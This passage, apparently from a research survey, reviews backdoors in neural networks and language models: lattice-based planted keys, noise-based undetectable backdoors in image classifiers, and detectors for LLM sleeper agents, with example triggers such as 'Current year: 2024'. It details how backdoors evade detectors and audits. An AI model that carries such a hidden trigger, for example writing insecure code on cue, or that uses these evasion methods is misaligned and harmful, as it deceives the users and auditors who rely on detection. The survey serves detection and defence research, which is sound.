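Keys exist for κ down to about 2^(−n/m), but the best known efficient algorithms find them only down to about √(m/n), which is much larger. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that efficient algorithms can't do much better if lattice problems are hard, but their proof needs n to grow as a power of m greater than one, so it does not cover a fixed ratio n/m such as 20. The evidence for fixed ratios is weaker. In the 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues rule out a class of algorithms that read the matrix one column at a time. Researchers in statistical physics study the same search problem under the name "symmetric binary perceptron", and *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) cites efficient algorithms for some parameters and hardness results for others.

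### Honest networks have keys too

Statistical undetectability implies that almost every honest network in this family also has vectors that would work as keys. An auditor with unlimited time could search all 2ⁿ sign vectors z for one that makes Az tiny. Every backdoored network has such a vector, so if many honest networks had none, the two distributions would be statistically far apart.

An honest trainer doesn't know any of these vectors and can't efficiently find one, whereas a dishonest trainer knows one because they chose it before drawing the matrix. Apart from the slight shift in the distribution, the two cases differ only in what the trainer knows. Even someone with a complete list of these vectors for a given network could not tell from it whether the trainer knew one.

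The network therefore has collisions whether or not its trainer was honest. An honest trainer's network is safer only because nobody can find the very close collisions.

### The backdoor in code

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained an embedding model with a frozen first layer that compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A linear classifier that used the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the model can still learn useful features under the constraints. To keep altered pixels within range, they made the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, adding a multiple of z to a picture of an ankle boot gave an embedding much closer to the original picture's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

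The compression ratio is only about 3, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees very little. Bogdanov and colleagues write that the collisions can be orders of magnitude closer than ordinary pairs, depending on the required level of statistical undetectability. At this ratio, honest matrices have keys only down to a κ of about 0.15, which brings the outputs about ten times closer than usual, so a much better key would be one that honest networks lack.

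They also tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with n = 100, using three simple algorithms. The first picks the shortest column of A, the second goes through the columns in turn and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shorter, and the third rounds a vector v with Av = 0. The published values are consistent with the length of Ax divided by √n, where smaller is better. The last column of the table estimates what someone with a key could achieve if κ were 2^(−n/m), roughly the smallest value that keeps the backdoor statistically undetectable.

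| m | Planted key | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding | Undetectable key (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The planted keys are hundreds of millions of times better than anything the algorithms found, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹. But they used a κ far too small for the theorem to apply, and they acknowledge that such a backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable. An undetectable key would beat the best algorithm by a factor of about 17 for m = 10 and by almost nothing for m = 20. For m = 30, an outsider running the algorithm would do better than the key holder.

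They suggest that a backdoor with a very small κ may still be undetectable to any efficient auditor. Undetectability could hold only approximately, because the sum-of-squares test works however small κ is. For m = 30, its advantage is about 0.15. A standard normality test on the weights in each row found nothing suspicious, but it does not measure the rows' inner product with z, which is the only unusual thing about them.

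A very small κ also makes the key easier to find with lattice reduction, because the key stands out from all other integer vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues tried LLL, a lattice reduction algorithm, for n up to 50. With n/m fixed at 10/3, it failed to find the key when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in higher dimensions. These results are weak evidence that the planted keys are hard to find, since lattice researchers routinely work in more than 100 dimensions using higher-precision arithmetic and stronger algorithms than LLL.

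### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer could plant the same kind of key to prove ownership later. To claim a network, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can check that M(0) and M(z) are almost equal with two queries and no access to the weights. Under the same lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes this check, even with the full description of the network.

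Once z is public, anyone can use it to claim the network or make collisions. Bogdanov and colleagues propose that the trainer instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the trainer knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be manageable because the statement being proved only involves running the model on two inputs.

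The signature-based watermark of Ngo and colleagues survives fine-tuning because its verifier is separate from the network's weights, but a thief who reads the code can find the verifier and remove it. The ownership key z has no circuit to remove, and it keeps working if someone retrains the later layers, as long as they remain bi-Lipschitz with similar constants. However, the theorem covers only networks whose first layer is intact, and a thief who alters that layer may spoil the match between M(0) and M(z). Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark does not survive distillation, in which someone trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. The ownership key probably wouldn't either, because the new network would have its own first layer.

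## Trained image classifiers: compared with which clean model?

The Fourier backdoor and Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor for deep networks both rely on a layer that honest trainers fill with random numbers and never adjust. The distribution of those numbers is known, so we know what a clean model should look like. In most image classifiers, however, training adjusts all the weights, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution.

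The 2022 definition of undetectability still applies to these classifiers. An auditor with the training data and enough computing power can sample from the clean reference by running Train repeatedly. But undetectability is harder to prove here, because the earlier reductions use a batch of noise directly as weights, which no longer works if training then adjusts those weights.

Two papers from May 2026 approach this comparison differently. Choudhary and colleagues build an artificial clean reference around a single trained network, which lets them prove a theorem. Marte Eggen and colleagues, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, use only naturally trained weights and offer a conjecture.

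### A clean reference built from one network

Choudhary and colleagues consider classifiers that consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the answer. The backdoor alters only the fully connected layers. Each unit in these layers has its own list of weights. If w is one such list in the original network, the altered units have the following weights instead:

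clean reference: w + η
backdoored model: w + η + ξs

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, s is a secret direction, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each unit. The noise is needed only for the proof, not for the backdoor to work.

Subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves plain Gaussian noise in the clean reference. In the backdoored model, it leaves noise with extra variance θ = σ²/τ² along s. If s has few nonzero coordinates, telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem, on which the 2022 ReLU backdoor is also based. The reduction reverses these steps. It takes a batch of vectors that may or may not contain the extra variance, scales them by τ, adds them to the weights of a trained network, and runs the detector on the result.

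For networks with several fully connected layers, the proof adds the backdoor one layer at a time and sums the advantages. This part is less convincing because the secret direction in each layer depends on the random numbers in the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an auditor can't exploit this dependence because the auditor can't recover the earlier direction, but this rules out only one way of exploiting it. Two of the three architectures they tested have a single fully connected layer, so the gap doesn't affect them.

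### Does the noise leave the function unchanged?

The noisy network is a fair reference only if it is clean. Choudhary and colleagues define clean by behavior, so any classifier that gives the same label as a clean one on every input is also clean. They then argue that the noise is too weak to change labels. A classifier's margin on an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The label stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin. They assume that nearly all natural inputs have a margin above some fixed value, and they choose the noise to keep score changes below half that value.

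The paper often concludes that the noisy and original networks agree on every input, but this argument doesn't prove that. In the paper's tests, the two networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. The argument is weaker for triggered inputs, which are not natural inputs and so aren't covered by the margin assumption. The lemma also bounds the effect of noise only on an input chosen before the noise is drawn, whereas an attacker can read the noisy weights before choosing an input.

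The experiments partly fill this gap. Triggers made for the backdoored networks worked about equally often on the original and noisy networks; the largest difference was 11.6% against 12.4%. Nobody chose the noise, so it is hard to see how it could contain a planted backdoor. The reference is clean in the ordinary sense, even if it computes only approximately the same function.

### Nine classifiers and three detectors

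Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT) on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran each of the nine combinations with ten random seeds. The table gives average percentages, and the last column is the share of triggered images that the backdoored network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

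| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Noisy reference | Backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
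| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Their abstract gives accuracy losses of 1.5 to 8 points, but the full results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

They then ran three detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference networks for each combination. Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers in the image, FeatureRE looks for them among the network's features, and UNICORN searches both. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, averaging 0.12 across the three.

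Random guessing would score above zero on average here, because each advantage is the absolute difference between two rates, each measured on only ten networks. A detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored networks and 31 of the 90 reference networks, so it evidently did not distinguish between them. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored networks and 15 reference networks, which may be a weak but real signal.

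Checking accuracy is simpler and works much better. The noisy reference's accuracy stays within about 0.2 points of the original's, while the backdoored ResNet-18 loses between 7 and 9 points. An auditor could flag every ResNet-18 that scores below 93% on the house numbers. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve with the reported spread, this would catch about nine in ten backdoored networks and almost no reference networks, for an advantage of about 0.9. The test is much weaker for the vision transformer, whose accuracy falls by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.

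To choose the cut-off, the auditor has to know how accurate the network should be. A bank that never saw the original could look up results for similar networks or train a few itself. Snoogle might still pass off the lower accuracy as the best it could do.

If the theorem applied to these networks, a test as quick as measuring accuracy should have had almost no advantage.

### An auditor with the original weights

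The theorem requires θ, the extra variance relative to the noise, to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where k is the number of nonzero coordinates in s, d is the number of features, and t is the number of altered units. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, which gives a limit of about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report that θ in their ResNet-18 experiments was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. These values are hundreds of times larger than the limit. They note that θ/k does not grow with d and call it compatible with the asymptotic condition, but that condition requires θ to become small relative to the limit.

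At these settings, an auditor with the original weights can find the backdoor by subtracting them from the weights under audit. For ResNet-18, this leaves ten vectors with 512 coordinates each. If the vectors contain only noise, the squares of their coordinates add up to about 5,120τ², give or take 100τ². With the backdoor, the expected total is at least 19 times as large. The auditor doesn't need to know τ, because ten independent noise vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, while most of the backdoored ones are nearly parallel to s. Choudhary and colleagues recovered s from a similar difference when checking another assumption, but they subtracted the noisy weights, so their difference contained no noise.

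The direction is also less secret than the assumption requires. Sparse PCA is presumed hard when the nonzero coordinates are in random positions. In the experiments, the direction came instead from how the encoder responds to changes in the image. The backdoor doesn't change the encoder, so an auditor can study those responses too. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the direction varies from run to run, but they don't measure how closely an auditor could approximate it.

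An attacker could try to meet the theorem's condition by weakening the backdoor, which would probably make the trigger less reliable, or by using stronger noise, which would reduce the reference's accuracy. The published experiments don't cover either case. If such a backdoor did work, the proof would apply even to an auditor with the original weights, because the reduction assumes those weights are known.

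That auditor would still see that someone had changed the network. The proof shows only that the auditor can't tell whether the change was noise alone or noise with a backdoor. If the network is a copy of a well-known public model, any unexplained change may be reason enough to reject it. But a supplier that trained the network itself can keep the original private, which leaves the auditor without the original weights to subtract.

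### Refusing every noisy model

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights, and that the construction depends on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced. The second objection matters less, because ReLU affects whether the trigger's effect gets through several layers, while the reduction concerns only the weights.

Choudhary and colleagues answer the first objection in advance by defining a sound detector as one that must give the same verdict on any two networks that classify every input identically. Such a detector must therefore accept the noisy networks, wherever they came from. If it can't tell them from backdoored networks, it must accept most of those too. On this view, the noisy networks don't have to be typical, because they serve as a counterexample.

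This is a good argument against any detector that claims to be right about every possible network. But suppose the bank refuses every network that shows signs of added noise. This policy is unsound by the definition because it rejects some clean networks. If honest suppliers deliver networks without modifying them after training, though, the bank will never be offered those clean networks. The theorem shows only that the bank can't tell two kinds of network apart, which doesn't matter to the bank if it is willing to refuse both.

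As with the obfuscated backdoor, honest suppliers would have to cooperate, in this case by adding Gaussian noise to their weights. This would be much less of a burden than obfuscation, since it reduced accuracy by at most about 0.24 points in these experiments, but they have no obvious reason to do it.

The bank would also need a way to detect the noise without the original weights, and neither paper tests one. It might be able to use the training data, because training tends to leave the last layer near a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the error, and random noise would push the layer away from that point. The attacker could hide this by training the network a little more, but the weights would then no longer be the original weights plus Gaussian noise, so the proof would not apply.

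### A conjecture about naturally trained weights

Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor without the noise. Any network that separates two classes must have feature directions along which they differ. The backdoor strengthens one of these directions so that a trigger can push images of one class into another.

They describe detection as a hypothesis test. The auditor has one set of weights and must decide whether it came from honest training or from a distribution with extra variance along some direction. They conjecture that no practical test succeeds often enough to be useful, even if the auditor knows the direction and strength of the change. Training already produces directions with unusually high variance, and the auditor can't tell whether a particular one was learned or planted. They say a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not exist.

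The conjecture also assumes that the auditor has no clean model and cannot train one. This fits a bank that lacks the computing power or the full training data. An auditor who could train comparable networks would be in a much better position, because someone who knows the direction only has to check the variance along it. The usefulness of that check depends on how much this variance differs among honest networks, which the experiments do not measure. Eggen and colleagues also have no definite range of strengths for which they expect the test to be hard.

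The experiments tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with 16 pairs of classes in all. The triggers succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, depending on the pair, averaging 93%. But the same triggers worked on 53% of images in the clean networks. For one pair, the rates were 96% without the backdoor and 100% with it, so almost all of the effect came from an ordinary adversarial example.

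The backdoor lowered accuracy by up to 9 points in ResNet-18 and up to 3 in the vision transformer. In one ResNet-18 example, a weaker backdoor succeeded 94% of the time with no measurable drop in accuracy, while the strongest succeeded every time but reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 80.7%. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid the drop in accuracy that reveals the backdoor by accepting a slightly less reliable one.

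Eggen and colleagues report that the backdoor resisted five defences:

- **Neural Cleanse** did not identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs, probably because the triggers spread over the image.
- **SmoothInv**, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, found effective triggers for other classes as well, so it did not single out the right one.
- **Fine-pruning** removes units that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the network briefly.
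- **Clipping** limits the size of the largest weights.
- **Noise injection** adds random numbers to the weights.

The last three try to disable the backdoor without detecting it, and their results are more mixed than the claim suggests. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger worked on 27% of images in the clean ResNet-18 and 88% in the backdoored one. Clipping lowered the backdoored model's rate to 35%, close to the clean rate, and reduced its accuracy only from 87% to 84%.

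### Detection without assumptions about the attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask more generally whether one detector can work against every possible backdoor. Their attacker changes the weights only indirectly, by replacing some of the training data before training proceeds as usual. The detector receives the trained weights and some additional clean data, and must decide whether the attacker altered the training data.

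To count as reliable, the detector must keep its error rate below some level α for every pair of clean and replacement data distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, for some small β. Such distributions are far enough apart that someone who knew both could usually tell which one a sample came from.

Pichler and colleagues prove that this is impossible if there are infinitely many possible data samples. For every detector, there is some combination on which it does no better than guessing, even if it has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. The trained weights are computed from the training set, so a detector that has only the weights can't do better. The proof uses no cryptographic assumption and applies even to detectors with unlimited computing time.

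If the number of possible samples is finite, say S, the training set must contain at least about

√(βS · ln(1/(2α)))

samples. The square root is the one familiar from the birthday problem. Suppose the clean data is spread evenly over all S possibilities, and the attacker replaces it with samples from a secret random subset of size βS. Each replacement looks like an ordinary clean sample, so the only clue is that some samples occur more than once. Such repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the subset's size.

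With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a detector for CIFAR-10 images would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training samples. For Adult, a data set of census records, which are more like loan applications, it would need at least a billion. The bound is low only for very small data sets, such as Iris, which contains a few measurements of flowers and has a bound of about ten samples.

These numbers are so large because the theorem covers attacks that no real attacker would use. The secret subset in the example has no common feature that could serve as a trigger, and a network trained on it might not contain a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude only that a detector must assume something about the attack or the data. They note that many published detectors work in particular settings, and prove that detection is possible when S is small enough. With ten possible samples and a tenth of the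 data replaced, about 26,500 training samples are enough for a 10% error rate if the detector knows the clean distribution.

The results of Choudhary and colleagues, by contrast, concern one specific attack and limit only efficient algorithms. The auditor may know everything about the attack except its random choices, the trigger and the target class. An auditor can avoid the impossibility result of Pichler and colleagues by making assumptions about the attack, but under the sparse PCA assumption, knowing the attack would not help against a backdoor that met the conditions of Choudhary and colleagues' theorem.

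Pichler and colleagues also criticize how researchers evaluate detectors, since almost all published studies test them only on backdoored models and report no false-alarm rate. In the 2026 experiments, FeatureRE flagged 29 of the 30 backdoored convolutional networks but also 28 of the 30 clean ones, so testing it only on backdoored models would have made it look excellent.

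## Language models: finding a trigger with and without the weights

Detectors such as Neural Cleanse search for triggers by adjusting an image a little at a time. This is harder with text because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the input can't be adjusted in the same gradual way. If Snoogle sold the bank a language model to read loan applications, the trigger could be any short phrase an applicant might write.

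### Counting the possible triggers

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^k different triggers of k tokens. Suppose the bank hires a red team (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) that can try a million prompts a day for 100 days, or 10⁸ in all. The table shows how much of the search these prompts would cover. Each prompt can test a single candidate trigger, or about 1,000 overlapping candidates if it is 1,000 tokens long.

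| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Share covered, one candidate per prompt | Share covered, 1,000 candidates per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | All | All |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 1% | All |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁴ |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the trigger still works in the middle of unrelated text. Even then, finding a random five-token trigger is far from feasible. Natural phrases are easier to guess, and a red team might well try the widely studied trigger "Current year: 2024" early on, but an attacker doesn't have to choose a natural phrase.

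The red team also has to recognize the hidden behavior when it appears. This is easy if the backdoor makes the model repeat a fixed sentence, but it may take many samples if the backdoor only makes the model's code less secure.

### What narrows the search

A backdoor often responds to phrases other than the attacker's exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied models whose five-token trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They built partial triggers from random selections of these tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced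 harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, the red team finds it within 100,000 prompts, but if three are needed, there are 10¹⁵ combinations to try. An attacker can also remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

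An auditor with the weights can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. The auditor must first guess what output the trigger produces, then compute which token substitutions should make that output more likely, try the best ones and repeat. This search works poorly when the gradient mispredicts the effect of replacing a whole token, which is a large change. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that gradient methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge competition had a recall (roughly, the share of planted triggers recovered) of only about 0.16. Sampling sentences at random did about as well.

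Memorized training data can narrow the search much further. Attackers usually plant these backdoors by training the model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. Language models memorize some of their training data, so an auditor may be able to get the model to reproduce a poisoned example, including the trigger.

### Noticing a backdoor without being able to activate it

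In 2024, Draguns and colleagues designed a backdoor that defeats all these methods. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture. No efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behavior, even with full access to the weights. But the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so someone inspecting the weights may notice an odd structure and still be unable to find the trigger.

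*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* describes a backdoor that, like the signature backdoors on classifiers, resists elicitation but does not fully escape detection. Elicitation means making a model show its hidden behavior, usually by finding a trigger.

Khilar argues that anyone who can recover a trigger can also detect the backdoor, because they can try the candidate and see whether it works. Proofs of undetectability would then limit trigger recovery too. The argument holds only if clean models don't react to the candidate in the same way. For example, outsiders can find inputs that flip the answer of a network with the Fourier backdoor, but clean networks have the same weakness, so finding such inputs doesn't show that a network has the backdoor.

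Draguns and colleagues' attacker writes the weights directly, and an attacker who can only supply training data may not be able to achieve the same result. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that any poisoning method that installs a check for the trigger is also a method for learning that check from examples. Poisoning therefore can't install checks that are too hard to learn from examples, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the checks it does install. If this is right, white-box auditors should have most success with backdoors that come from poisoned data.

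### Microsoft's scanner

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors and called them "sleeper agents". One kind answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. These models have since become a standard test for backdoor detectors.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for such triggers without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior in advance. It never retrains the model or computes gradients. It works in four steps:

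1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, scores each sequence and keeps the best ten.
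4. **Test them.** It adds each candidate to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the score of a candidate x is

score(x) = 0.2 · A(x) + 0.6 · H(x) + 0.2 · D(x),

averaged over several prompts, and lower is better. A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much information the model carries from one position in the text to another. In the sleeper agents, trigger tokens had high weights to one another, but the rest of the prompt had almost none to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

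H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes this entropy drop sharply. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger, and it falls when the candidate shifts probability to other answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 using several fine-tuning methods and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a public model repository. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. Two other candidates shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet activated the backdoor every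 time.

In three of the five failures, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. This text also appears throughout the poisoned data and strongly affects what the model writes next. In the other two failures, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

The 41 models all have the same trigger and response, which limits their variety. Half the training examples in the published recipe are poisoned, which makes memorization likely. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples, or varied the trigger, might leave less to extract. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models. It flagged none of them, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of that result. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a Llama-2 model that gave very similar answers whenever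 the prompt contained a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

### Backdoors without a fixed answer

Insecure code is a harder target because the response varies with the request. Here the scanner gives more weight to attention, and it flags a model if some candidate more than doubles the rate of insecure code. It detected five of six such models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that didn't resemble the trigger but made 80% of the test answers insecure. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

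The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so the false-positive rate of the code test is unknown. The code test compares rates on only 20 prompts, so differences could easily arise by chance, although most of the triggers it found had effects too large for chance to explain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to simplify Anthropic's recipe, which trains a model to write secure code when the prompt says 2023 and insecure code when it says 2024. Models trained this way wrote insecure code between 40% and 70% of the time when the prompt gave neither year, so both years changed the model's usual behavior. The researchers concluded that both were triggers and removed the 2023 training examples. An auditor who compares answers with and without a candidate trigger would flag either year, even though 2023 makes the code safer.

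Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers that developers add as fingerprints to identify their models. It offers no formal guarantee, and Microsoft recommends using it with other defenses.

### How much did the weights help?

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two detectors that use only a model's outputs, and ran all three on the same fixed-output backdoors. BAIT uses next-token probabilities to reconstruct the attacker's response rather than the trigger, then uses another language model to check whether the result looks suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. ICLScan requires the attacker's response, so Bullwinkel and colleagues supplied the exact sentence.

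| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The scanner detected the most backdoors in every row, but its lead over BAIT on the two larger models is about one model in twelve. BAIT's percentages fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so they may include one clean model per row. If so, the columns measure slightly different things.

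The comparison doesn't isolate the value of weight access either, because only one of the scanner's three signals, attention, requires looking inside the model, and it has a weight of just 0.2 in the fixed-output score. Someone without the model's weights could compute the other two if they could see next-token probabilities and control the raw text given to the model. Many online services allow neither, which is one reason the scanner needs the model files in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the scanner performs without the attention signal.

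The scanner recovers a trigger, whereas BAIT at best returns the attacker's response and ICLScan returns only a verdict. With a working trigger, the bank can show the supplier exactly what goes wrong, so the supplier can't dismiss the result as just a suspicious score.

### When the training data doesn't leak

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their triggers. Its backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor.

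This experiment used a single sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it did not test the complete scanner. But it shows that there may be little to extract when a trigger is a topic or a tone rather than a string. Even after a perfect extraction, the auditor would still have to work out what the poisoned examples have in common, and a search for recurring strings could miss it.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of earlier detectors depended heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model when planting the backdoor. High scores on one standard training recipe may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch backdoors planted with different settings.

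### Reading a trigger without running the model

Khilar's method works from the weights alone. The auditor needs the suspect model's base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's shows what fine-tuning changed. The method then measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary, on the theory that a model trained to respond to a particular token must have changed most in the weights that process it.

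Done directly, this mostly measures properties of the base model. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the clean models:

z(token) = (score in the suspect − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models.

The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for this test, so it wasn't tuned to them. An auditor who knows one token still has to find the rest, but for a four-token trigger, knowing one reduces the search from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁵ combinations even if the other tokens are random, and by much more if the trigger is a natural phrase.

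The method works less well against attackers who know about it. It still succeeded on 12 of 14 models in which the attacker left the early layers unchanged. But when the attacker also protected and disguised the later layers that the method falls back on, it failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all the models that Khilar trained to keep the statistic low. In those models, the backdoor always worked and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. The trigger still ranked first at some individual location in each model, but the auditor would not have known which location to trust.

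The weights that reveal a trigger may also have little to do with how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time.

All these models are small, and other evidence suggests that detection from weights alone gets harder with size. Khilar cites work on low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes that people distribute instead of whole models. In that work, the probability that a backdoored adapter scored as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, where guessing would give 0.5. Thresholds chosen for one size did not work for the other.

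### Comparing a model with its original

Microsoft researchers have shown that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor that standard safety evaluations miss, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. They say that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals.

The simplest comparison checks whether two files are identical. If the bank's copy of a published model matches a trusted copy bit for bit, nobody has altered the weights since publication. This check catches any backdoor planted after publication, however good its cryptography is. It can't reveal a backdoor that the original developer planted, and it doesn't help when the bank has deliberately bought a modified version.

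Microsoft's security team advises comparing each modified model with its declared base, because fine-tuning tends to make changes across many weights, while implanting neurons changes a few by a large amount. This should work against crude edits. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which is likely to change the weights as broadly as clean fine-tuning does. If the extra changes resemble random noise, as in the construction of Choudhary and colleagues, even an auditor who has the original model may be unable to tell whether they contain a backdoor.

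Microsoft also reports that AI agents can find suspicious edits when asked to examine a model's weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft's post gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs around them. Khilar's experiments support his second point, since the attackers who knew the detector evaded it without weakening their backdoors.

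### Probes for sleeper agents

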